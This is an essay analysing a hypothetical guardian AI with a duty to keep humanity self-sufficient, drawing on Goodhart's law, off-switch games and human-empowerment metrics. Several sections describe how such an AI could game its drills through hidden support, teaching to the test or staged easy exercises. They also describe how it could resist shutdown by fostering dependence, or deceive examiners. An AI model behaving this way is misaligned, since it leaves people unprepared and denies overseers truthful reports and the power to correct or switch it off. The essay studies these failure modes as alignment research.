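# Would a guardian AI train people for independence only in form?

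## A guardian AI, its duty to train people, and how the duty can be met in form only

A guardian AI is a very capable AI that people have entrusted with protecting humanity from catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or the release of a more dangerous machine. Nobody has built one. The idea belongs to a roughly twenty-year-old body of speculative writing on how a civilisation might survive its own technology. It raises the question of what would happen to the people under protection if the guardian broke down or became harmful. One answer is to give the guardian a second duty, to keep people able to manage without it. It is unclear whether a guardian would fully carry out this duty or do only the parts that somebody checks.

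### Two versions of the guardian

The more general version comes from philosophy. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own existence and to control the main features of its domain. A world republic or a dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine if nothing else had the power to thwart its plans. A singleton is attractive because it can solve coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that no single state can safely leave. Bostrom thought such a machine might be virtually undetectable in daily life while enforcing a few background conditions such as security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* include a similar guardian, the "Protector God", which acts only in ways that preserve people's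 feeling of control and hides so well that many of them doubt it exists.

Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) came closer to a specification. Goertzel, an AI researcher, imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, that would hold back dangerous technology while humanity worked out what it wanted. Its goals were to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing, to block technologies that threatened its work, and to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He chose the nanny metaphor because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

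Nothing on the list requires the nanny to keep people able to live without it. After 200 years, it hands over to another AI. A machine that ends water scarcity also removes most of people's opportunities to learn how to find, clean and pump water.

### What people lose under protection

Bostrom saw the general danger. If a singleton goes bad, "all the eggs are in one basket": no rival state can step in, and no better-run neighbour can serve as a model. He was thinking of bad rule, but the point carries over to plain breakdown. A world with one guardian has no second civilisation next door that kept its own engineers. (He added that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, which would help.)

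The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the slower danger enfeeblement, meaning that people lose their abilities as machines take over the work that required them. His remedy is a machine that sometimes declines to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how the loss builds up. People hand one small task after another to an AI, each time for a good reason, and every handover makes acting alone a little harder. Eventually they also lose the judgement to notice when the machine's advice is wrong. Past some point, going back becomes practically impossible even if everyone can see the risk. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to manage the affairs of an adult who cannot. The comparison is apt because a ward who never decides anything gets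 little practice at deciding.

A guardian that works well may make all this worse, because its purpose is to make failures rare. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents an evolutionary model of the trade-off. In a normal generation, people who depend on AI have one offspring each, while independent people have 1 − c, where c is the reproductive disadvantage of staying independent. When the AI fails, only the independent reproduce. Selection favours independence if failures are frequent, but if they are rare relative to c, it favours reliance and may leave too little independent ability to keep the AI in check. The model is not a forecast, since real people can decide to keep up a skill that gives them no advantage. But public spending decisions weigh the expense of training against the frequency of failures in much the same way.

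Dependence also weakens control over the guardian while it is still running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off can still find it very hard to do so because it has no replacement. Fallback systems, human experts who have kept their skills, and tested changeover procedures make switching the system off less disruptive.

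### The self-sufficiency mandate

Goertzel's list of goals lacks a self-sufficiency mandate, which could be added as a binding requirement that the guardian keep people able to survive and recover without it.

The mandate is meant to give people unassisted competence, which is what they can do when the AI is absent. Assisted competence is what they can do when the AI is present and able to help. A driver who finds every address with a navigation app has high assisted competence, and their unassisted competence is how well they can find their way when the phone is dead. While a guardian is working, though, assisted competence is nearly all that anyone sees. The direct way to observe unassisted competence is a withdrawal test, which means testing people with the AI removed.

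Someone also has to check whether the guardian fulfills its mandate, and a phrase like "able to survive" can't be audited. Drafters will replace it with things an inspector can count, such as hours of instruction or the share of households that pass a drill. This allows hollow compliance, in which the guardian meets the measured terms but people never gain the ability those terms stand for.

Some people feared that a nanny AI would change its goals and become a tyrant. Goertzel replied that power corrupts humans because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to drop them. Even if he is right, a guardian can meet its training duty in form only without changing its goals. This can happen when the designers wrote the goal as a measurement and the guardian pursues exactly what they wrote.

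### Four forms of hollow compliance

*Drills with hidden support.* Hidden support is help that the guardian gives during a test without the examiners knowing. Suppose a town rehearses the loss of its water supply. Examiners cut the guardian's link to the control room and watch volunteers open valves, prime a diesel pump and dose the water with chlorine. Upstream, the guardian still holds the reservoir pressure steady, as it does every day, and when a volunteer sets the chlorine too high, a controller that the guardian runs trims the dose. Water flows by evening, and the volunteers believe they restored it themselves. Such help need not look like cheating, because if the guardian were as unobtrusive as the one Bostrom described, examiners might not be able to tell where its ordinary services end. As one safeguard, Goertzel proposed that his nanny have a strong inhibition against any action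 that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. A guardian that followed this rule could hardly fake a drill, but the guardian itself would be judging what people would oppose.

A guardian AI can meet its duty in form only by fitting the curriculum to the test. For example, a school for electricity-grid operators examines its students on forty simulated faults. The guardian helped write the simulator, and it teaches those forty faults quickly and well. Graduates solve all of them in the exam from memory, without help, but can handle very little else. When a storm produces a fault that combines two of the forty, they work through their procedures one after another while the power stays out.

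Training can pass inspection even if people are competent only while the AI is present. For example, nurses in a rural clinic might diagnose patients while the guardian advises them through an earpiece. The inspectors know about the earpiece, which is standard equipment, and accurately record that the nurses reached the right diagnosis in nine cases out of ten. But they enter this figure on a form meant to record how well the nurses diagnose without help.

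A guardian that arranges its own exercises can choose easy scenarios and people who are likely to do well. The mandate requires a yearly exercise but leaves the arrangements to the guardian, which has the best weather forecasts and the best records of who can do what. It chooses a thirty-six-hour power cut during a mild week in May, in a valley full of retired engineers. The people there do well without any help. A February power cut in a city of tower blocks would go differently, and the exercise doesn't test for that.

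A guardian could combine these forms, and a carelessly written mandate would encourage this. It might do so to save effort or to keep its position, but the forms are the same whatever the motive.

### A hundred households without water

In a hypothetical drill, 100 households must each restore their own supply of clean water. With hidden support from the guardian, 95 succeed. Without it, only 30 would. Proper training would take the guardian more time and effort, but it would raise the number who could succeed without support from 30 to 70. Hidden support would bring the total to 95 whether or not the households had been trained, so the recorded result would be the same either way.

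| What the guardian does | Successes on record | Successes if the guardian were gone |
|---|---|---|
| No training, hidden support | 95 | 30 |
| Real training, hidden support | 95 | 70 |
| Real training, no support | 70 | 70 |
| No training, no support | 30 | 30 |

The top two rows differ by forty households but have the same score, so the score doesn't reflect that difference. Training uses resources without adding anything to the record.

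The third row shows a worse problem. If the mandate sets a pass mark of 90, a guardian that trains people properly and tests them fairly scores 70 and fails, while one that taught nobody passes. An authority that ranked guardians, or versions of one guardian, by their drill results would reject the honest one.

Running more drills would not help, because the error is not sampling noise. Testing ten thousand households would give a more precise estimate of the 95 in every hundred that manage in drills, but it would still not reveal that only 30 would manage if the guardian failed. Planners who trust the drill record will store emergency water for 5 households in every hundred, but 70 will need it if the guardian fails.

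### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The household example is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers, and defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Under the mandate, the goal (G) is unassisted competence and the proxy measure (M) is the drill score.

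The **regressional** form arises because any imperfect measure contains noise, so choosing the highest scores partly selects for luck. In the simplest model, M equals G plus a normally distributed error. Suppose an authority compares districts and luck accounts for half the variance in their scores. A district that scores 20 points above the average is then probably about 10 points better in real ability. If the authority copies the top district's training programme, it credits the programme with some results that came from luck, such as good weather. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no choice of measure avoids this effect, but in this form it is mild, and higher scores still mean more ability on average.

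The effect need not stay mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum, goal plus discrepancy, when the discrepancy is not normally distributed. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of the goal, and the measure M and the goal G are negatively correlated among the top scores. This result does not transfer exactly to pass rates, which cannot exceed 100, but a similar pattern is easy to picture. If most districts get a little unrecorded help and a few have nearly everything done for them, the most helpless people will have the best scores.

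In the **extremal** case, the relationship between score and ability holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extreme. Among districts that score between 40 and 70, the higher-scoring ones probably do have handier people. But if every district is pushed towards 99, households rehearse one pump and one sequence of valves until they have no time for anything else. Manheim and Garrabrant also give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. Similarly, a ten-step drill cannot record a score above ten, so it cannot distinguish competent people from barely rehearsed ones who also get full marks.

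In the **causal** case, the people who set the target can break the link between the measure and the goal themselves, even with good intentions. Suppose surveys find that households with a stock of water filters cope well in emergencies, because careful people both buy filters and practise using them. The authority adds filter stocks to the guardian's mandate, and the guardian delivers a box of filters to every household. Having filters then no longer indicates that a household is careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a close parallel in language models. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a system that learns to score answers by length will select for longer answers that are no better.

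In the remaining variant, called **adversarial**, an agent with its own goals does the damage. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen, and both apply to a guardian.

One is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The agent changes a cause of the measure that the regulator assumed was constant. Hidden support works this way. The examiners assumed that the guardian contributed nothing during the drill, but it contributed 65 households, which raised the result from 30 to 95. An agent can also raise the measure by selection, without changing any of its causes, as the guardian does when it chooses the valley of retired engineers.

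In the other route, which needs no bounty, the agent learns which measure the regulator will use and arranges the options beforehand so that whatever scores well also serves the agent. A guardian might offer people ten training programmes and arrange for the highest-scoring ones to rely on equipment only the guardian can repair. People who went by the scores would then, in good faith, choose a programme that keeps them dependent on the guardian.

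The first three variants can reduce the mandate to a formality even under a guardian that wants it to succeed. The adversarial variant is the most worrying because its size depends on how clever the agent is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded it because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and warned that the regularities it had measured might break down once models were. A guardian would be capable enough almost by definition. Schools and airlines already have trouble with scores that overstate ability, and the tutors there do not also run the institution, as a guardian would.

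### Refusal, failure and hollow compliance

Hollow compliance differs from two other ways a guardian can leave people helpless, because it hides the problem from them. If a guardian openly refuses to train anyone, there are no drills or scores, and everybody knows they haven't been trained. If it tries to train people and fails, perhaps because they forget what they learned or don't turn up to practise, the score is low. In the household example, the drill then correctly records that 30 households can cope, and people who know this can store water, shorten the supply lines or demand a different teacher. Under hollow compliance, the same 30 households can cope but the recorded figure is 95, so people have no warning and take none of these steps.

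Hollow compliance is harder to distinguish from honest failure when the guardian believes its own scores. A guardian that teaches the forty faults because it thinks the exam is good has deceived no one, but its sincerity doesn't help the operators. This still counts as hollow compliance, which means a gap between the record and the operators' ability, whatever the guardian intended. Intent matters in deciding what to do next, because a sincere guardian will help fix the exam once someone shows it the gap, whereas one that prefers the gap may treat the new exam as it treated the old one.

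Very little has been written directly about this. Writers on dependence ask whether people will keep their skills, and they mostly treat the loss as gradual and unplanned, with no teacher who has a duty to prevent it. Theorists are still refining Goodhart's law, as in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), but a guardian's duty to make itself dispensable is not one of their standard cases. So the claim that such a guardian would train people in form only is an inference. It has to rest on cases in which another teacher or trustee was responsible for the independence of the people in its charge: tutoring software, schools, airlines, colonial administrations and military advisers. None of them had a guardian's abilities, and most had rivals or superiors who could, at least in principle, inspect their work.

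## Would a guardian AI gain from keeping people dependent?

A guardian AI could have reasons to keep people dependent even if nobody gave it that aim. People who need the guardian are unlikely to switch it off, so an AI with reason to keep running benefits from their dependence. A kind guardian might conclude that training kills more people than it saves. And a guardian that works for a good score may find that secretly helping people in a drill takes less effort than teaching them. These arguments come from decision theory and economics, and applying them to a guardian is an inference.

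### Staying in operation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, explains self-protection with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome for its goal, and it will act to prevent it. This requires only a goal that extends into the future and enough understanding to see that shutdown gets in the way, not a survival instinct.

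A guardian AI whose goal is to protect humanity would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prevent pandemics while it is off. Omohundro imagined a robot that stops people from unplugging it. Dependence would have a similar effect without a struggle, because people with no replacement for the guardian would not dare to switch it off.

This argument shows that a reason exists but gives little indication of how strong it would be. A guardian whose goal is to hand over after a fixed term, like Goertzel's nanny, has reason to keep running until the handover but not after it. There is also a well-known formal argument that some machines would gain by letting people switch them off.

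### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, could be positive or negative. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields zero; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

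If the human always judges correctly, a robot designed to benefit the human never does worse by deferring than by choosing an alternative, because the human stops it only when its action would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm, because it can learn which from the human's decision.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a guardian is considering taking over a region's hospitals, which would be worth +10 to the people there if the idea is good and −20 if it is bad. The table gives the expected value of acting alone and of deferring, for two levels of confidence that the idea is good.

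| Guardian's confidence | Acts alone | Defers to people who never err | Defers to people who err 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A guardian that is 90 percent confident does better by deferring to people, even if they sometimes get it wrong, but at 99 percent it does better by going ahead alone because their occasional mistakes would do more harm than their corrections would do good.

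Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version of this trade-off. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, a rough measure of good judgement. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The incentive therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement, and it can turn negative when both are low. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It's clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

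Dependence makes people more like the toddler. In the example above, the guardian with 90 percent confidence gets 7.0 by acting alone. If people lose practice and start to err one time in five, deferring to them gets it only 6.8. The guardian then has a reason to stop asking, even if nobody intended that, and people would lose still more practice.

Later work adds further limits. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what the human wants. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it remains uncertain about what the human wants. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the AI information that the human lacks. They found that even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown,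 and that allowing limited communication can make it defer less. A guardian with worldwide surveillance would also know much that its overseers don't.

Designers can't solve this by making the guardian as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. Their game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about how much its proposed action is worth to the human. With other sources available, the robot might do better to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

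For a self-sufficiency mandate, the most important simplification is the assumption that shutdown always has a value of zero. In real life, its value depends on what people can do afterwards, and the guardian is responsible for teaching them. A guardian that wants the best for people has no reason to make shutdown worse for them. But one that wants to stay in operation could train people so badly that shutting it down would be too harmful to consider, while leaving its off switch untouched and passing every inspection of it.

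### When training seems to cost more lives than it saves

A guardian that cares only about saving lives could still object to the mandate, because realistic drills are dangerous. If a region practises living without the guardian for a month, its doctors will miss diagnoses that the guardian would have caught, and some households will drink unsafe water. Some people will die as a result, and the failure they were preparing for may never come.

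Suppose that a worldwide programme trains 8 billion people and raises each person's chance of surviving the guardian's failure by 0.5. It costs 100,000 lives, or one person in 80,000. If p is the probability that the guardian fails while the training is still fresh, the programme saves an expected p × 0.5 × 8 billion lives. This is more than it costs only if

p > 100,000 / 4,000,000,000 = 1/40,000.

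If the guardian puts its chance of failure at one in a million, it expects the programme to save 4,000 lives and cause 100,000 deaths. If its overseers put the chance at one in a thousand, they expect the programme to save 4 million lives. Both want as few deaths as possible and have done the arithmetic correctly, but they reach opposite conclusions about the programme because they disagree about the chance of failure.

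The guardian's track record can't settle this. Suppose that training stays fresh for a year and the chance of failure is the same every year. The guardian would have to run for about 120,000 years without failing before its record alone could show, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly chance is below one in 40,000. The guardian may know things about its own construction that no record shows, but a fault in its reasoning could both cause the failure and make it believe that failure is unlikely.

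A guardian that allowed for the chance that its estimate is wrong might support the training. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that its estimate of one in a million is sound, and thinks that otherwise the true chance is one in a hundred. Its overall estimate is then about one in 10,000, four times the threshold. A guardian that cares about lives would therefore oppose the training only if it were also extremely confident in itself. Confidence similarly weakened its reason to defer in the off-switch game.

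The threshold also depends on the other numbers, which are guesses. If training improves people's chances by only 0.05, the threshold rises to one in 4,000. If the guardian's failure might end the human species, anyone who cares about future generations will accept training at a much lower probability of failure.

A guardian that disagrees with its overseers can tell them so without making the training hollow. But if they overrule it, it must run drills that it estimates will kill people for almost no benefit. If the examiners count only passes, it can satisfy them in less dangerous ways, such as holding the drill in mild weather or correcting a dangerous dose of chlorine without telling anyone. The correction saves a family that evening, but it also records a pass for people who would have poisoned themselves. A strict rule against deceiving the examiners would stop the secret correction,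 but the guardian could still choose mild weather if the mandate let it set the date.

### When secret help takes less work than teaching

A guardian with no view about its own survival and no objection to drills may still neglect the teaching because the score doesn't require it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem in human employment. A worker divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and receives a fixed payment plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. When the tasks compete for the worker's effort, a higher reward draws effort away from whatever the employer can't measure. Critics of test-based pay for teachers had already warned that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to drill the basic skills on the exam.

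One of their results concerns a builder working on someone's home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and work done without attention to detail is worth nothing. In the model, any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder put all his effort into speed, so the best contract pays a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

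Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers cases in which a reward helps. If effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the employer should reward the measured task more. A guardian that prepares households for a drill might learn which valves people can't turn, which could improve its other lessons. Hidden support doesn't have this benefit, because it raises the score without anyone learning anything.

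In the hundred-household drill described earlier, suppose proper teaching takes the guardian 10 hours per household, or 1,000 hours in all, and raises the number who can restore their water unaided from 30 to 70. That is 25 hours for each additional success. Hidden support raises the recorded number from 30 to 95, and might take only one hour for each of those 65 additional households. If so, a guardian that pursues the highest score for the least effort will provide the support and skip the lessons, which would add nothing to the record.

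People do this too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. She didn't need a plan to keep them ignorant. Current AI models also take similar shortcuts when they aim at a score.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expected machine learning to make the problem much worse. Trial and error over a huge number of strategies is a powerful way to reach goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. He predicted that automated law enforcement would eventually lower complaints by creating a false sense of security and hiding its failures. A drill with hidden support also gives a town a false sense of security.

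If the recorded benefit of teaching is zero, even a tiny drawback can be enough reason for a guardian to avoid it. Saving 1,000 hours may not matter to a very capable AI, which would perhaps have capacity to spare. But teaching also takes up people's time, and a guardian with a second score for public satisfaction would lose points whenever it made households spend their evenings priming pumps.

### How the terms of the mandate change the gaming

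A good score can also be useful to an AI that wants to stay in operation. Christiano argued that systems which seek influence for its own sake would do well in training, because performing well is a way to gain influence. Under a mandate, though, the guardian might lose its position if its pupils perform well. Whether it gains from high or low scores depends on the consequences the drafters attach to them.

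| Term of the mandate | What the guardian gains from | Likely gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Its role ends when people pass | Continued failure | Slow teaching, unusually hard drills |
| The authority punishes or replaces it when people fail | Recorded passes | Hidden support, easy drills |
| Both of the terms above | Scores between the two marks | Progress that never quite finishes |
| It earns a reward for yearly improvement | A low starting score | Poor results at first, then steady gains |
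| It loses credit for deaths in drills | Safe drills | Mild weather, secret rescues |
| Nothing follows from the score | Nothing | No gaming for the score, but perhaps no teaching either |

In the first row, the guardian wants to keep its role. If it teaches slowly, the low scores are accurate, because people really can't cope without it. The guardian hides the reason for the scores, and overseers may blame the pupils or the difficulty of the subject instead. An examiner who looks only for false passes would find nothing wrong.

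The same term creates a different danger if the guardian aims only for a high score. It could use hidden support to get people to the pass mark and then step down on schedule, leaving a population in which 95 percent passed but only 30 percent can get clean water.

Retiring a guardian when it succeeds and punishing it when it fails creates two incentives that don't cancel out. Suppose the guardian must retire at a score of 90 and the authority replaces it below 60. A guardian that wants to stay will keep the score near 75. Honest teaching of a difficult skill could also keep the score there for years.

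The last row corresponds to the builder's fixed fee. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that contract works because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks. A mandate without consequences can remove a guardian's reason to cheat, but it doesn't provide a reason to teach, so a guardian that wasn't already willing to teach would do nothing.

### Would an aligned guardian make itself unnecessary?

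A guardian AI's own values could lead it to end people's dependence. An aligned guardian, meaning one whose goals match what people want for themselves, might regard their dependence as its own failure. Designers could make its central value people's lasting ability to govern their own affairs. Such a guardian would use its power to build up people's abilities until they no longer needed it, then withdraw voluntarily.

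A guardian AI could judge whether people were ready for independence by looking at their institutions. It wouldn't have to wait until everyone was wise or unselfish, which would be hard to measure and easy to fake. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage shared resources without private ownership or central state control under certain conditions, including clear boundaries, a say for members in making the rules, monitoring, and penalties that increase with repeated offences. A guardian could look for these conditions in a town's water board, for example. It could step back once enough communities ran themselves well for the wider system to remain stable without central coordination.

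This is a good answer to the worry about self-continuation, because staying in operation has no value for such a guardian once people can manage. It also removes the reason to fake passes. But the guardian still has to know when people are ready, and it can't observe whether a community would cope without its help while it is still helping. A water board may settle every dispute itself, for example, but face only small disputes because the guardian's forecasts keep supplies steady. People might also be able to live without the guardian from day to day and still need its protection against threats such as an engineered pandemic. Designers would also have to turn the value into a precise objective, and at least one such formal objective, maximising human power, creates its own incentives towards dependence.

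Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argued that people living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree however well it treated them. He relied on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to take account of the affected people's interests as they see them. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it. People would likewise depend on the AI's continued goodwill, which would give them good reason to pander to it.

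Sparrow held that an AI which could harm people if it wanted to would dominate them, even if its designers guaranteed that it would never want to. He accepted that this case stretches the republican idea of freedom to its limits. Freedom would require an AI that could not act against people, and he doubted that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

If Sparrow is right, dependence harms people even when the guardian has no chance of failing, and a calculation of lives saved and lost leaves that harm out. The mandate would only partly reduce it. Sparrow regarded citizens' ability to overthrow a government as the ultimate check on its power, and people who can't get water without a guardian can hardly threaten to get rid of the guardian. Self-sufficiency would make the threat more credible, but a guardian with a large force of robots could still interfere with people whenever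 it chose. Sparrow concluded that the risk of creating a superintelligence is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to one. Someone more afraid of an engineered pandemic might accept a guardian anyway and still count the loss of freedom against it.

### Is the mandate irrelevant if the guardian is misaligned?

A sceptic could say that the mandate is useless whether or not the guardian is aligned. An aligned guardian would train people properly without audits, while a misaligned one would deceive or overrule the auditors, since it has enough power to protect the whole world. On this view, all the effort should go into alignment rather than the wording of a training duty.

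A guardian might not stay partly aligned for long, so partial alignment may not escape this dilemma. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that such intermediate situations are unstable and tend to move to one extreme or the other. People with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to undo most of the damage from badly chosen targets. If they had already lost the power to reverse things, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

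The objection doesn't account for breakdown. Alignment concerns a guardian's goals, and a guardian with excellent goals can still fail. People would then need their own skills as much as if it had turned against them, but a well-meaning guardian that rated its own failure as almost impossible might never have taught them those skills.

The wording of the mandate does matter for some guardians between the extremes, such as one that cares about people but is overconfident, or one that pursues its drill score exactly as written. Neither aims to take over, and both might work towards a better test if the overseers wrote one. In the same discussion, Christiano thought that people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Where they failed, he expected that they would typically still have solved enough of it to avoid the most overt failures at first, though this period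 might be short in calendar time, perhaps on the order of a year.

Shulman's argument also depends on people noticing what is wrong. They can ask a fairly well aligned AI to fix a fault they know about, but a record of 95 successes gives them no reason to ask. The intermediate period can also be dangerous even if it is short. If the guardian breaks down in its tenth year, people will have to survive with the skills they have then, even if its designers had planned improvements for the twentieth.

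The sceptic has a stronger case against a guardian that wants to keep its power and understands the tests better than the examiners do. Christiano thought that suppressing influence-seeking systems depends on having some advantage over them in knowledge or understanding. Once it is gone, the systems can avoid detection and may take over the means of detecting them. He also found it hard to see how people could withstand a widespread failure of automation without a large, deliberate effort to reduce their dependence on machines, and warned that such an effort might be very expensive. A self-sufficiency mandate would be an effort of this kind, and it would have to start while examiners could still tell whether a pump crew was working without the guardian's help.

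## An AI instructed to maximise human power

A guardian that valued people's ability to run their own lives would need a way to calculate it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a formula and ran a small experiment. They revised the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their AI's only aim is to increase what people can achieve over the long term. This is the closest formal proposal to the self-sufficiency mandate, but the formula counts what people can do with the AI's help.

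### How the formula scores one person

The AI considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, rather than trying to find out what the person wants. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the kitchen tap runs clean. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, and lowers the figure a little for delay. It bases the estimate on a model of how people behave, including their habits and mistakes.

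The AI then raises each probability to a power ζ, which must be greater than 1; Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Squaring gives more weight to reliability. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain scores 1² + 1² = 2, while someone with a 50 percent chance at each of four outcomes scores 4 × 0.5² = 1. Without the squaring, both would score 2.

Finally, the AI adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits:

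I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

Here C₁, C₂ and so on are the probabilities for the separate goals. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so 2 goals make 1 bit and 16 goals make 4. Because of the logarithm, the bits from separate areas of life add up. Someone who can choose among 4 jobs and, independently, among 8 homes has 32 combinations, or 5 bits, which is 2 bits for jobs plus 3 for homes.

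Heitzig and Potham derived most of this from a list of conditions that a measure of power should meet. One is that the names of the goals make no difference. Clean water therefore counts as one goal among many, although a person without it will soon be unable to achieve the others.

### Adding up people and time

The AI could raise total power by giving nearly all of it to a few people, and Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that discourages this. In its simplest setting, a person who is certain to be able to reach n goals adds 1/n to a total loss that the AI tries to keep small. Two people with two such goals each have a total loss of ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to a single goal, that person's loss alone is 1, so the total stays above 1 however many goals the other person gains.

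Gains to two other people could outweigh that loss, though. If three people start with two goals each, the AI can increase the total by taking away one person's last choice and giving each of the others more than four goals. Designers can prevent this by raising the inequality aversion setting, ξ. No gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with two goals can then outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. That limit is 1 other person at ξ = 1 and 1,023 at ξ = 10.

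The AI then adds up these losses over all future moments, with less weight on later ones, and can put extra weight on periods when people have little power and on uncertain outcomes. It favours actions with better long-term scores but doesn't always take the best-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might drive those to extremes, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

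### Help from the AI counts as the person's power

When the AI estimates someone's chance of attaining a goal, it assumes that it will keep acting as it plans to. The notation in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows this by making each person's power conditional on the robot's policy.

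Suppose two people can each attain 16 goals with the AI's help. Without it, one could attain 2 and the other 8. The formula measures assisted competence, so it gives both people 4 bits of power at present, although alone the first would have only 1 bit and the second would have 3.

For an ordinary assistant this is reasonable, because it would have no reason to help if its help didn't count. For a guardian it means that teaching people a task the guardian already does reliably adds nothing while the guardian is working. If the guardian's pumps already provide clean water with probability 1, teaching someone to prime a pump can't raise that probability. The lessons also use time the guardian could spend making a seventeenth goal attainable.

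Heitzig and Potham also suggested using their measure to limit an AI that has another task. The AI could then take only actions that keep people's long-term power from falling below its present level. A guardian under this limit could still replace a skill with a service, as long as it expected the service to continue.

### Would the AI teach people anyway?

Heitzig and Potham say their intuition is that an AI instructed to maximise human power would teach people useful skills, give them information and help them make better decisions. They don't prove this, but part of their model supports it. The AI assumes that people make mistakes, and people who make fewer mistakes can use more options.

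In the model, an AI that can offer a person any number of options should offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person picks the right one. With ζ at 2, raising β from 3 to 4 increases the number of options from about 19 to 54 and the person's power from about 2.4 to 3.8 bits. If the AI can raise β by teaching, it has a substantial reason to do so.

Better judgement is worth having whether or not the AI is present. But the AI gains just as much by teaching people to choose well among its own services, though this leaves them unable to replace those services. The argument therefore supports teaching judgement more strongly than teaching practical skills that the AI already supplies.

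Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment doesn't settle the question. They put one robot and one simulated human in a small grid with a locked door that the human couldn't open. The robot didn't know which cell the human wanted to reach, and it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, each with a different random starting point, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

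This shows that an AI can learn a useful sequence of actions from the power measure alone, without a reward for the human's goal. The help also lasted, because the door stayed open without the robot. But the human had no skill to learn, the robot never broke down, and nobody could pause it, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot would make people independent or keep serving them. Heitzig and Potham presented it as a proof of concept and called for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

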